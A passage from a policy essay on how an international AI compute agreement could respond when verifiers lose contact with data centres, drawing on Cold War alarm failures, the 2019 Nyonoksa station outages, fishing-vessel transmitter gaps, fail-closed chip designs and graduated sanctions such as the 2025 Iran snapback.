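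On 24 November 1961, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, lost contact with the radar stations meant to warn it of a Soviet missile attack. At about 5 a.m., a signal board at its headquarters in Omaha showed that something was wrong with the radars. Officers tried to check with the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

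Fryklund (1962) reported in *False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways* that the officers could think of two explanations. Either an attack had begun, since an enemy would sensibly destroy the radars first, or the equipment had failed. Both seemed unlikely. Intelligence agencies had seen no Soviet preparations, although the United States and the Soviet Union were in a crisis over Berlin, and duplicate circuits were supposed to make it impossible to lose all the lines at once. Without waiting to find out which explanation was right, SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, ordered the alert bombers, already loaded with hydrogen bombs, to get ready for take-off. Contact returned after slightly more than four minutes, and none of the bombers took off.

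According to Fryklund, the backup lines "all ran together at one point". An account published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which draws on research by the political scientist Scott Sagan, places that point at a relay station in Colorado where a motor had overheated. Disaster-Wise's blog *DEFCON Diaries* (2014) instead attributes the failure to a telephone technician's mistake. In either case, SAC had treated one failure as several.

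Negotiators of an AI agreement could make the same mistake by assuming that separate contracts mean separate cables. A data centre may buy connections from two companies whose fibres run through the same trench, and a satellite link on the roof may depend on the same power supply as both. Engineers would have to trace each route on the ground, then switch the routes off one at a time to check that the others kept working. The resulting map would be useful to an attacker, so the parties would need to restrict who saw it. The US military kept the 1961 alarm secret for four months, partly so that it could correct the fault before an enemy learned of it.

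SAC could also reach the radar station at Thule, Greenland, by a route that did not pass through Colorado. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, it radioed a B-52 flying nearby, and the crew contacted the station and reported no attack. An AI verifier could similarly ask a neutral country's embassy to send someone to look at a silent data centre, which would be slower but would not depend on the host's network.

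### The Bomb Alarm System: a separate signal for lost contact

The US Air Force's Bomb Alarm System, built by the telegraph company Western Union, became operational on 1 September 1962. The network distinguished a dead line from a nuclear explosion. It had sensors at 98 places in the United States and at the radar stations in Greenland and Alaska, according to a declassified history by NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command.

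Computers Are Bad's *Bomb Alarm System* (2022) describes a network of sensors for detecting nuclear explosions. Each sensor, usually on top of a telephone pole, looked for the double flash of light that such an explosion produces. Normally, it sent a steady tone to a nearby signalling station. A control centre polled the stations every couple of minutes, and each replied "green" if it was receiving the tone or "yellow" if it was not. A sensor that detected a double flash replaced the tone with two others in sequence, and the station reported "red". A broken wire could not produce that sequence, so the system should never have reported lost contact as an explosion.

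A sensor had to survive long enough to send the red signal, so the designers put three around each target, about 11 miles from the centre, to give them time to report before the blast reached them. Each reported to a different control centre, in case an attack destroyed one or two of the centres. Engineers could apply the idea to AI by giving a monitoring device a battery, so that it could report an opened casing even if someone had cut the power first.

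The network could also locate a break. The stations were connected in loops, some more than a thousand miles long, and messages travelled around each loop in one direction. A station that received no poll for two and a half minutes sent a report anyway. If a line broke, only the stations beyond the break could still reach the control centre, so operators could tell which stretch of cable had failed. That would be valuable in an AI agreement, because fewer parties could have cut a cable inside a guarded compound than one at sea.

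Operators could test a sensor remotely by setting off flash lamps inside it, which should have produced a red signal. This test showed that a flash would trigger the alarm, but it could not rule out red signals from other causes. During the power cut in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, every affected alarm should have shown yellow, but two in different cities showed red because of circuit errors. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the display was consistent with nuclear explosions having caused the power cut, and the command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert, though the military apparently did not.

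A false "tampering" signal from a monitoring device in an AI data centre would be more dangerous than the device going silent, because the verifier would have been told that faults cannot cause that signal. Engineers should therefore test the devices in power cuts, fires and tremors before the agreement starts, and publish how often each hazard triggers a false signal. The rate would be higher in a war, since a bomb landing nearby might crack a device's casing.

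By 1968 SAC could check on Thule by direct radio, a bomb alarm, and an independent radio link through a B-52 circling nearby. On 21 January that year, the B-52 caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base with nuclear weapons on board. Their conventional explosives went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. If they had, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation points out, the same accident would have turned the bomb alarm red and cut both radio links, exactly as an attack would.

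### Nyonoksa, 2019: five stations stop reporting

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five employees of the state nuclear corporation, Rosatom. American experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Within days, several Russian stations that measure radioactive particles in the air stopped sending data to the Vienna-based Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear tests.

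Russia had seven such stations operating. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that only two were sending data by 13 August and that two more had resumed by 20 August. The table compares the silent stations with the path of the radioactive cloud in a simulation released by the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo. The arrival times come from the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*.

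| Station | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the cloud | Sending again by 20 August? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August | No |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August | No |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August | No |
| Bilibino | 13 August | 15–18 August, if at all | Yes |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not given | Yes |

Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". A CTBTO representative also attributed the silence at Dubna and Kirov to a failed connection, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. On 20 August, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, argued that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was none of the CTBTO's business. He had a legal point, because the test-ban treaty is not in force and the network operates provisionally. But Russia would have had little need to make this argument if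 its only problem had been a network fault.

Many outside experts thought Russia had cut the data off deliberately. Its defence ministry ran both the stations and the missile test (Meduza, *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast*, 2019). In *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, Pollack (2019) suggested that Russia may have wanted to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home, or to stop foreigners from working out the engine's design from the mixture of particles. He also reported a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of one another.

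That calculation rules out five separate faults, but Russia had blamed its network, and a single network fault could cut off many stations. A shared fault is less likely to explain the order in which the stations stopped. The two nearest the explosion stopped just before the cloud would have reached them, and Zalesovo stopped on the day the cloud was due there. Bilibino and Peleduy fit a cover-up less well because they are thousands of kilometres from the test site, although a cautious official might have switched off more stations than necessary.

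Some of the missing data arrived later. Reuters' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) reported that on 20 August Zerbo said Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "backfilling data", and praised the Russian operators' co-operation. Anne Pellegrino, an American expert quoted by DW, thought the silent stations had probably kept recording without sending their results. If so, only the transmission had stopped, which either a network fault or an order could cause. The first two stations to return were the ones that would have revealed least about the early cloud.

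Late in August, Russia's own weather service reported finding short-lived forms of strontium, barium and lanthanum in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. These come from nuclear fission, so a reactor was almost certainly involved. Pollack noted that the list revealed little else, so Russia could admit to the reactor and still have a reason to withhold the stations' detailed measurements.

A deliberate cut is the better explanation, but the public evidence for it is circumstantial. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) nonetheless states as fact that the detectors were "strategically deactivated" along the cloud's expected path. An early visit by CTBTO technicians might have settled the matter, or network equipment records might have done so by showing whether the link had failed inside the stations or further along.

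### When the explanation comes late

The United States has also accused China of blocking data from its test-ban monitoring stations. Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern* quotes a more routine explanation from the CTBTO. The stations had stopped sending data in 2018, after the tests needed to certify them, and resumed in August 2019, once China and the CTBTO had finished negotiating contracts for running them. A CTBTO spokeswoman added that there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019.

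If a public notice in 2018 had given the reason for the interruption and the event that would end it, the accusation would have been harder to sustain. But a state can also schedule "maintenance" for the week in which it plans to cheat. An AI agreement could limit each site's planned outages to a few hours a month and require the operator to switch off the chips during any that lasted longer.

Stored records can reveal more, because they cover the period when access was lost. In the invented peacetime example used earlier, 258 of 10,000 states lose access, and 160 of those are breaking out. Suppose that nine in ten of the 98 compliant states could later produce a complete signed record of what their chips had done, but only one in 20 of the states breaking out could produce a convincing one. The probability that a state was breaking out would then be about 8 per cent if it produced a convincing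 record and about 94 per cent if it did not, compared with 62 per cent before anyone checked the records.

War makes a missing record weaker evidence of a breakout, but a complete record is still strong evidence of compliance. If bombs and fires destroyed the records in half of the compliant states, a missing record would raise the probability of a breakout only from 8 per cent to about 14 per cent, while a complete record would lower it to less than 1 per cent. Storage would therefore be useful in wartime mainly because it would let compliant states clear themselves. Cameras that had kept recording did this in the Ukrainian case described earlier.

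In an AI agreement, the record would have to survive whatever cut off contact with the data centre. The operator could keep two copies in fireproof cases at opposite ends of the site, encrypted so that an enemy who captured one could not read it. But governments would be reassured only after contact returned, and by then a breakout might have succeeded.

### Ships that switch off their transmitters

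Fishing provides the best data on telling whether a signal was lost deliberately or for technical reasons. Large vessels carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position to nearby ships and satellites. A crew can switch it off to hide illegal fishing, but signals also disappear for innocent reasons, such as when messages from many ships in one area interfere with one another.

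Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels*, looked for deliberate disabling among the gaps in fishing vessels' signals from 2017 to 2019. They first mapped how well satellites normally receive the signals in each part of the ocean. They then classed a gap as suspected deliberate disabling if it lasted at least 12 hours and began more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in a place with good reception, on a vessel whose signals had been coming through regularly until then.

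They found more than 55,000 of these events, which together hid about 4.9 million hours of activity, or up to 6 per cent of the total. The average gap lasted nearly four days. Many of the gaps were near the waters of Argentina and West African countries and in the north-west Pacific, all places where officials worry about illegal fishing. Disabling was also more common near disputed sea borders and in areas where fishing boats transfer their catch to cargo ships, which can help disguise where the fish came from.

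The method identifies gaps that poor reception is unlikely to explain, but it cannot prove that anyone switched off the transmitter. There was no list of confirmed cases to check the results against, and a transmitter can break down even where reception is perfect. The method also excludes short gaps and any gap close to shore. A deliberate cut does not prove illegal fishing either. Welch and colleagues found signs that some crews were hiding from pirates, or from competitors who might follow them to good fishing grounds. An innocent government might similarly hide its chips from an enemy.

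An AI verifier could copy the first step by measuring how often, and for how long, each site's connection ordinarily fails, before any suspicion arises. A four-hour silence would then be much more suspicious at a site that has never had one than at a site that has one every month. However, the verifier would have far fewer cases to learn from, because each large data centre has its own cables, power supply and staff, whereas thousands of fishing vessels cross the same waters and show what normal reception is like there. A state planning a breakout could also study the same statistics and cut the connection in a way that looked typical.

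### Chips that stop when their licence runs out

Engineers could make a loss of contact harmless, whatever the cause, by using fail-closed chips, which stop working when they lose contact or authorisation. In the usual design, the chip needs a licence, a short signed file that permits a certain amount of use. When that amount is used up, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed a version for existing chips that would need only an update to their built-in software, though he acknowledged that it would not withstand physical attacks.

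A state that expelled inspectors and cut every cable could then keep running its chips only until their licences expired, so other governments would have less need to guess its intentions. But to keep 10,000 H100s under the draft's training limit, the licences would have to expire within about 2.3 days, and any longer interruption would halt every service that depended on those chips.

Counting operations instead of days would not solve this, because a chip used around the clock to answer doctors' questions performs about as many operations as one used to train a model. The chip would need to detect what kind of work it was doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which have this as one aim. A second processor, whose design anybody could inspect, would monitor how the AI chip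 was used, and both would sit inside a protective enclosure. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with, and the enclosure might destroy the AI chip if it detected tampering.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that states could use such devices either to report what the chips were doing, leaving the response to governments, or to enforce agreed rules automatically. If the devices only report, somebody still has to interpret a missing report, whereas automatic enforcement would stop the chips without that judgement.

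An automatic stop treats every long interruption as a breakout, however unlikely that is. On the wartime figures used earlier, it would halt the chips in 12 compliant states for every state that was breaking out. If hospitals, banks or electricity companies relied on those chips, a broken cable would end up harming their patients and customers. A country might also be using some of the chips to direct its air defences.

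If cutting a cable or jamming a satellite link would stop a country's AI chips a few days later, its enemies would have a reason to attack those links and the computers that issue the chips' licences. A government that expects to be attacked would probably refuse to use licensed chips in its armed forces and ask for a military exemption. The exempt data centres would then be an obvious place for a forbidden training run.

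A less disruptive design would restrict the chips instead of stopping them. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be fast enough to answer users' questions in text, but too slow for the constant data exchange of ordinary large-scale training. If chips switched to this mode when they lost contact, most hospital services could continue. A single group of 128 H100s would take about six months to perform 10^24 operations.

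The fallback would still leave some dangers. The same group could reach the draft's lower cap for further training of an older model, 10^23 operations, in about 18 days. A state could also keep running a forbidden model it had already finished. And the limits depend on training methods that need fast connections. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they do, slow links between groups would protect much less.

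### Who can stop the chips

If one government controls a device that can halt another country's computers, it can use that device as a weapon. Baker and colleagues therefore advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

With licences, the effect of such a rule depends on whether the parties must agree to stop the chips or to keep them running. Suppose five governments, including the United States and China, each hold a key. If a renewal needs all five signatures, any one government can halt the chips by doing nothing. If it needs only one, a single ally can keep a cheating state's chips running. If it needs three, at least three governments must refuse before the chips stop, so neither the United States nor China could stop them alone. Both countries would then want their friends among the other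 three governments.

Negotiators could add some protection against accidents and jamming. When the network is down, a courier can deliver a licence on a memory stick if the roads are open. Each site could also keep a sealed emergency licence that would leave a record when used. A two-day reserve would allow 10,000 H100s to perform about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, just under the limit for one run, so a site that size could not have a much longer reserve. Smaller sites could, so hospitals could keep some of their chips in small, separate clusters.

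Governments would also have to trust that the chips contained no other switch. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, including the possibility of remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. An agreement would require China to accept openly the kind of switch it had objected to, though under rules it had helped write and on devices its own engineers had examined.

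### What exists in late 2026

Much of the simpler equipment, such as signed messages, backup routes and tamper-detecting seals, is old technology in everyday use, and a verifier could install it around a data centre without changing the chips. Some AI chips already have secure boot and Confidential Computing, the security features described earlier. In December 2025, Nvidia described software that would let data-centre owners check where their chips are. Using it is optional, and it cannot switch anything off.

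Fail-closed chips for a treaty are much further away. No AI agreement requires them, and no complete FlexHEG appears to be in commercial use. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then attach it to existing chips. They also warned that most of the verification methods they surveyed would need years of research. Two years later, the version they described still seems to be at the planning stage.

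Harack and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. That effort would involve fitting data centres with special-purpose monitoring hardware and building at least one computing centre that all sides had checked. Until then, a verifier could use sturdier sensors to learn when and roughly where contact had failed, but it would still need people to find out why.

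## Which responses should follow and how fast

Better equipment can shorten the wait for an explanation, but other governments still have to decide what to do while they wait and if no explanation comes. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, raised this problem in his January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?". Negotiators were then arguing about how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. He argued that even near-certain detection will not deter a government that expects to escape the consequences.

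### Detection without consequences

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) sorts the possible consequences of a violation into four groups. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might respond politically, restore the military position it would have had without the agreement, or take military measures beyond that.

Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He also doubted that injured governments would keep up sanctions, since other policies might matter more to them than punishing a past violation. Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* that Iklé thought merely restoring the balance would also be a weak deterrent. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", since a cheat gains if undetected and ends up no worse off than before if caught.

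Suppose cheating succeeds one time in five and gains the cheating state 100 units when it does. If other states respond to the failed attempts only by restoring the balance, cheating gains 20 units on average. To make cheating unattractive, they have to impose a loss of more than 25 units each time they catch it. Iklé therefore wanted them to be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice", in which they would spend more on defence and accept the risk of a faster arms race.

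That threat is less believable in an AI agreement. To restore the balance, members would have to resume the training that the agreement had stopped, and those who signed because they thought such training endangered everyone would be endangering themselves. They need responses that hurt the violator, or stop its chips, while their own limits stay in place.

Members also need one another's help to respond. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's, because the cheating did not threaten them. Allies had also come to distrust American evidence after several disputed accusations. Telemetry would help because every member could receive the same signals and see at the same moment that they had stopped, although members would still disagree about the reason.

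### How long a breakout takes

This calculation assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is slightly below the rate assumed earlier, because very large clusters tend to waste more of their capacity. A hundred thousand chips would together perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second.

| Operations performed after the cut | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
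| 10^23 (the draft's cap on further training of older models) | 6.9 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 (the draft's ban on new training runs) | 2.9 days | 6.9 hours |
| 10^25 | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 5 × 10^26 (close to estimates for the largest runs of 2025) | 4 years | 145 days |

If the dangerous threshold is 10^24 operations, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach it before diplomats could do anything useful. If the threshold is 5 × 10^26, diplomats would have almost five months. A state that passes 10^24 has certainly broken the draft's rules, but models of that size already exist. Governments could therefore reasonably treat 10^24 as the start of a violation and a larger figure as the point at which a breakout succeeds.

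The 145-day estimate also applies only if the state starts from nothing. Ten thousand hidden chips running for two years could complete half of the 5 × 10^26 operations, and the declared chips would then need only 72 days for the rest. They would need two weeks if the state had already completed 90 per cent, and about 35 hours if it had completed 99 per cent.

In a post defending the draft agreement, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s or their equivalent would escape monitoring. A state that controlled all 500,000 and could run them together would finish in 29 days without using a declared site. New algorithms would shorten all these times. If they kept cutting the necessary computation by two-thirds each year, the 145 days would shrink to 48 after one year and 16 after two.

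Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that AI capabilities are so hard to predict that a penalty may come too late, so an agreement should rely on chips that block forbidden work. They are probably right about a breakout that takes hours, but the hardware does not yet exist. Until it does, negotiators will have to pick a threshold, calculate how long each state would need to reach it with the chips it has, and shorten every response deadline as algorithms improve.

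Detecting a violation much faster than anyone can respond to it has little benefit. Baker and colleagues note that if requesting and discussing an explanation takes days, making verification a few hours faster may not be a priority.

### A ladder of responses

Baker and colleagues list five increasingly serious responses to ambiguous evidence. The table adds three more that governments have used or threatened in other disputes. The times and costs are rough judgements, since nobody has used any of these measures to enforce an AI agreement.

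| Response | How soon it has an effect | Cost if the alarm is false | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Hours to days | Very low | There is nothing to undo |
| Focused investigation | Days to weeks | Staff time and some exposure of secrets | It can end at any time |
| More intrusive checks | Days to weeks | Loss of commercial or military secrets | No, because inspectors cannot unlearn what they saw |
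| Temporary shutdown of suspect clusters | Hours, if the host co-operates | Lost services and income, possibly weaker defences | Yes, though not the losses in the meantime |
| Partial penalties | Days to weeks | A limited fine or loss of privileges | Yes, if the host gets its money back |
| Sanctions | Months | Heavy losses for the host and its trading partners | Legally yes, but often slowly |
| Release from reciprocal limits | At once in law, weeks or months in practice | Loss of the restraint the agreement was meant to secure | Only partly, because trained models remain |
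| Force | Hours to days | Deaths and perhaps a wider war | No |

Clarification works best if officials who know each other are already in place. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a permanent commission in 1972 to handle questions about compliance with their missile treaties. An AI agreement could set up a similar commission with engineers on duty at all hours, so that governments don't have to search for the right contact in a foreign ministry during a training run.

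A focused investigation applies the usual methods more intensively at one site. The verifier might rerun more samples of the declared work, interview more staff or send more inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that the expense of these investigations gives the host a reason to keep its equipment in good order. They compare the approach with nuclear inspections, where the IAEA may respond to an unclear finding by recounting all the material at a site, which is slow and costly.

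More intrusive checks let the verifier learn more. A routine test might show only whether a cluster complied. If the result is unclear, the host could let the test reveal more, then allow some of its own employees to examine the declarations, and finally show its program code to foreign inspectors. Each step reveals more information, and the host cannot undo the disclosure. A government under attack may therefore prefer to switch off its chips, even though that step comes later in the sequence of responses.

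A shutdown is also the only one of the five measures that stops the training. During an investigation, the chips keep running unless someone orders them stopped. But a shutdown covers only the clusters that other states know about, and Baker and colleagues warn that it could be very expensive, so they reserve it for extreme cases. However, 100,000 linked chips could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in just a week of correspondence, so the largest clusters may need to stop early while small ones keep serving hospitals and banks.

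Partial penalties deal with a state that hides one large violation behind a series of ambiguous small ones. Suppose the penalty for a proven violation is 100 units and investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a particular fault was deliberate. If each such fault carried a penalty of 20 units, a state that staged five would lose the full 100, but a compliant state with one genuine fault would also lose 20. To avoid this, each member could pay a deposit when it joins. The verifier could freeze part of it after a suspicious fault and release the money if the records showed that the host had not caused the fault deliberately.

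Daley also favours graduated consequences, but for a more modest agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. He suggests enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access, with the parties agreeing in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. He argues that a regime that finds a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model gives its members "information, not a warning". By that standard, graduated responses are useful only if states can work through them before the training ends.

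Sanctions often fail this test. Three or four companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced AI chips, so their home governments could stop deliveries within a day. But the chips already in the country would keep working, and a breakout that needs only 145 days could go ahead without new ones. Iklé thought sanctions would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said they helped bring its leaders to a deal. Sanctions would probably be most useful for deterring a state before it starts, or for persuading one that is keeping its options open.

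Force is fast enough, and MIRI's researcher believes that leaders who feared extinction would be prepared to use it. He imagines them threatening to destroy the AI infrastructure of a state that could not prove its innocence, and calls this "verification at gunpoint". But an innocent state whose cables had broken might be unable to prove anything in time. If it had nuclear weapons, a mistaken attack could cause the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent. Even a justified attack would fail if someone had already copied the model to another country.

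### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger starts a response whenever a defined event occurs, for example when no telemetry has arrived from a state for six hours. With a discretionary trigger, officials or a council first decide whether to respond.

The automatic version addresses most of Iklé's worries. No one has to persuade an ally, no government can put off an unpleasant decision for the sake of a trade deal, and a potential cheat knows what to expect. But like the rule of proof, it punishes a host when an outsider cuts its cable, and a cheat can avoid the penalty by restoring contact after five and a half hours.

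Officials with discretion can take into account that a storm or a war caused the loss of access. They can also hesitate, bargain or veto, and a government that expects this has less reason to obey the rules. Discretion matters most for severe measures, because mistakes there are hard to reverse. A sensible agreement would make inspections and requests for clarification automatic, but require a deliberate decision before any use of force. Measures in between could begin automatically and continue unless a large majority voted to stop them.

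### Deciding before anyone is accused

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors, wanted governments to make the difficult decision before they knew which state it would affect. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he proposed that the UN Security Council adopt two binding resolutions that named no country.

Under the first resolution, if a state gave notice of leaving the NPT after the IAEA had found it in non-compliance, the notice would automatically count as a threat to international peace. The state would have to surrender the nuclear materials and equipment it had received under safeguards. Under the second resolution, a state that did not co-operate fully to correct its non-compliance would have to suspend uranium enrichment, plutonium extraction and similar work until it did.

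Goldschmidt counted obstructing inspectors and interfering with their equipment among the clear cases of non-compliance. He left smaller problems, such as late access or inconclusive camera footage, to the judgement of the inspectors' superiors. Under his plan, the Agency would still have to make a finding of non-compliance, so a broken camera would not automatically trigger a response. Once the Agency made that finding, there would be no further argument about what should follow.

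He also showed that a report to the Security Council need not be a punishment. After Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA's Board reported the programme to the Council in March 2004 "for information purposes only" and praised Libya's co-operation. The United States lifted some of its sanctions the next month. An AI agreement could use a similar label when a member admits a violation and helps to correct it, which would make other members less afraid to confess.

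The Council has not adopted Goldschmidt's resolutions. In 2009 it only encouraged suppliers to seek the return of nuclear goods from a state that left the NPT. Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state until January 2021, thinks stronger rules are unlikely. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, he mainly blames Russia and China, which he says tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. His account is that of an adversary, but China did keep the Council from acting against North Korea between its withdrawal and its first bomb test.

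Ford also describes resistance from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Many of them consider the NPT unfair because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and they do not want to make it harder for the others to leave. Ford rejects their reasoning but agrees that some withdrawals might be justified. He imagines a democracy that has lost American protection and faces invasion by a nuclear power. A rule against every withdrawal would cover that case too, and it would change the terms on which states joined.

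Instead, Ford wants like-minded governments to commit in advance. They could pass laws that impose sanctions when a violator leaves the treaty, and supply nuclear goods only to states that agree to return them if they leave. He concedes that this would be weaker than a binding resolution.

Ford's approach is attractive for AI because the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan make essential chips, components or machinery, and they could agree on a common response without asking Washington or Beijing. They could write into each contract that spare parts and technical support stop if the buyer's government expels inspectors. However, they might not apply such a clause to the United States, on which most of them depend for their defence.

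### The sanctions that returned to Iran

In one case, the UN Security Council fixed a response in advance, and governments used it. *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed that year's nuclear deal with Iran and provided for ending earlier UN sanctions, but it also included a "snapback" procedure for restoring them.

Normally, sanctions need a vote in favour, and a single veto blocks them. Snapback instead required a vote to keep sanctions lifted. If a party to the deal notified the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance", the Council had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Unless the resolution passed, six earlier resolutions came back into force at the end of the 30 days. The United States, Britain or France could therefore each bring the sanctions back by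 vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it.

The 30 days also gave Iran time to reassure the others. If the state that had complained told the Council that the problem was solved, the sanctions stayed off.

France, Germany and Britain (the E3) started the procedure on 28 August 2025. Loss of access was only one of their reasons. In their letter of notification, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), they wrote that Iran had accumulated more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, although the deal allowed only 300. They also wrote that Iran had enriched uranium at a forbidden site, tested advanced centrifuges and stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required, and that the IAEA had lost its continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges even before the bombing in June. A joint statement on the German Federal Foreign Office's website also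 stressed that the most sensitive sites were outside IAEA monitoring.

The procedure was quick, but the E3 took years to decide to use it. They wrote that Iran had publicly stopped keeping the deal more than six years earlier. They had tried the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 and held several rounds of talks after that. They probably acted when they did because the power to restore sanctions was due to expire in October 2025.

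Russia disputed the trigger the next day in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025). At the Council, China blamed the crisis on the United States for abandoning the deal in 2018. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from one participant. On 19 September, four members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China also proposed extending the deal by six months, but the proposal failed, and the sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September.

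The E3 had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed co-operation with inspectors, dealt with its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Davenport (2025) reports in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* that the Europeans found the Cairo arrangement inadequate, partly because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites. Iran's foreign minister said he had made reasonable proposals and that the United States had blocked a compromise with France.

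Iran then suspended the Cairo arrangement but stayed in the NPT. The suspension was predictable. Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) had reported on the day of the vote that Iran would probably reduce its co-operation with the Agency, and the Council had noted in the 2015 resolution that Iran would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal.

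The bombed sites were already closed to inspectors before the sanctions, but the sanctions ended the only agreed plan for getting back into them. Nobody can tell whether Iran would have carried out that plan if the E3 had waited.

Negotiators on AI could copy the reversed vote. The United States might relax its export restrictions on chips, and China its restrictions on rare-earth minerals, for a fixed period that both had to agree to renew. After an unexplained loss of access, either could let the old restrictions return, and the other could not veto that decision. But a trigger that depends on one government's belief is easy to abuse, so the agreement should also require a specific event, such as 72 hours of silence and a refused visit. It should state that both countries must keep admitting inspectors even if benefits are suspended. Such a clause might not have changed Iran's behaviour,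 but it would have left less room for argument about what Iran was still required to do.

### A naval clash, hour by hour

Suppose warships from two member states exchange fire in disputed waters and one sinks. Within minutes, all telemetry from one of the countries stops, including data from the devices on the 100,000 chips in its largest clusters. A torpedo may have broken a cable, the army may have ordered a blackout, or the government may have started a breakout under cover of the fighting.

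The automatic rule in this example takes effect after six hours of total silence. The other members then impose sanctions, and their own training limits lapse. The staged rule gives the host 72 hours but sets a duty for each part of that period.

| Hour | Automatic rule | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The telemetry stops and the clock starts | The telemetry stops, and the verifier at once asks for an explanation |
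| 1 | The host may explain, but this does not affect the deadline | The host must acknowledge the request on a line kept separate from the two navies |
| 6 | Sanctions begin and training limits lapse | The host must name the suspected cause and either open a backup link or start switching off its large clusters |
| 7 | A new run could now have passed 10^24 operations | The same |
| 24 | Developers in other countries prepare larger runs | Analysts check satellite images to see whether the data centres are cooling |
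| 48 | Governments argue about whether to reverse the measures | A technician from a neutral country must have reached the sites, unless the chips are verifiably off |
| 72 | The measures continue | If the host has neither admitted a technician nor switched off, chip deliveries and market access stop; anything harsher needs a vote |

The shutdown comes much sooner than the week suggested earlier for 10,000 chips, because this host has ten times as many. The deadlines for access are longer than the 24 hours in the draft by Scher and colleagues, because technicians may have to travel through a war zone.

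If a torpedo did break the cable, the host might reconnect after 30 hours and send stored records that show no forbidden training. Under the staged rule, the other members would have nothing to reverse. Under the automatic rule, sanctions would have been in force for a day, and two governments whose navies had just fought would have to agree to lift them. The host might meanwhile have taken the sanctions as preparation for a wider attack, and ending the limits would have added to the pressure to race.

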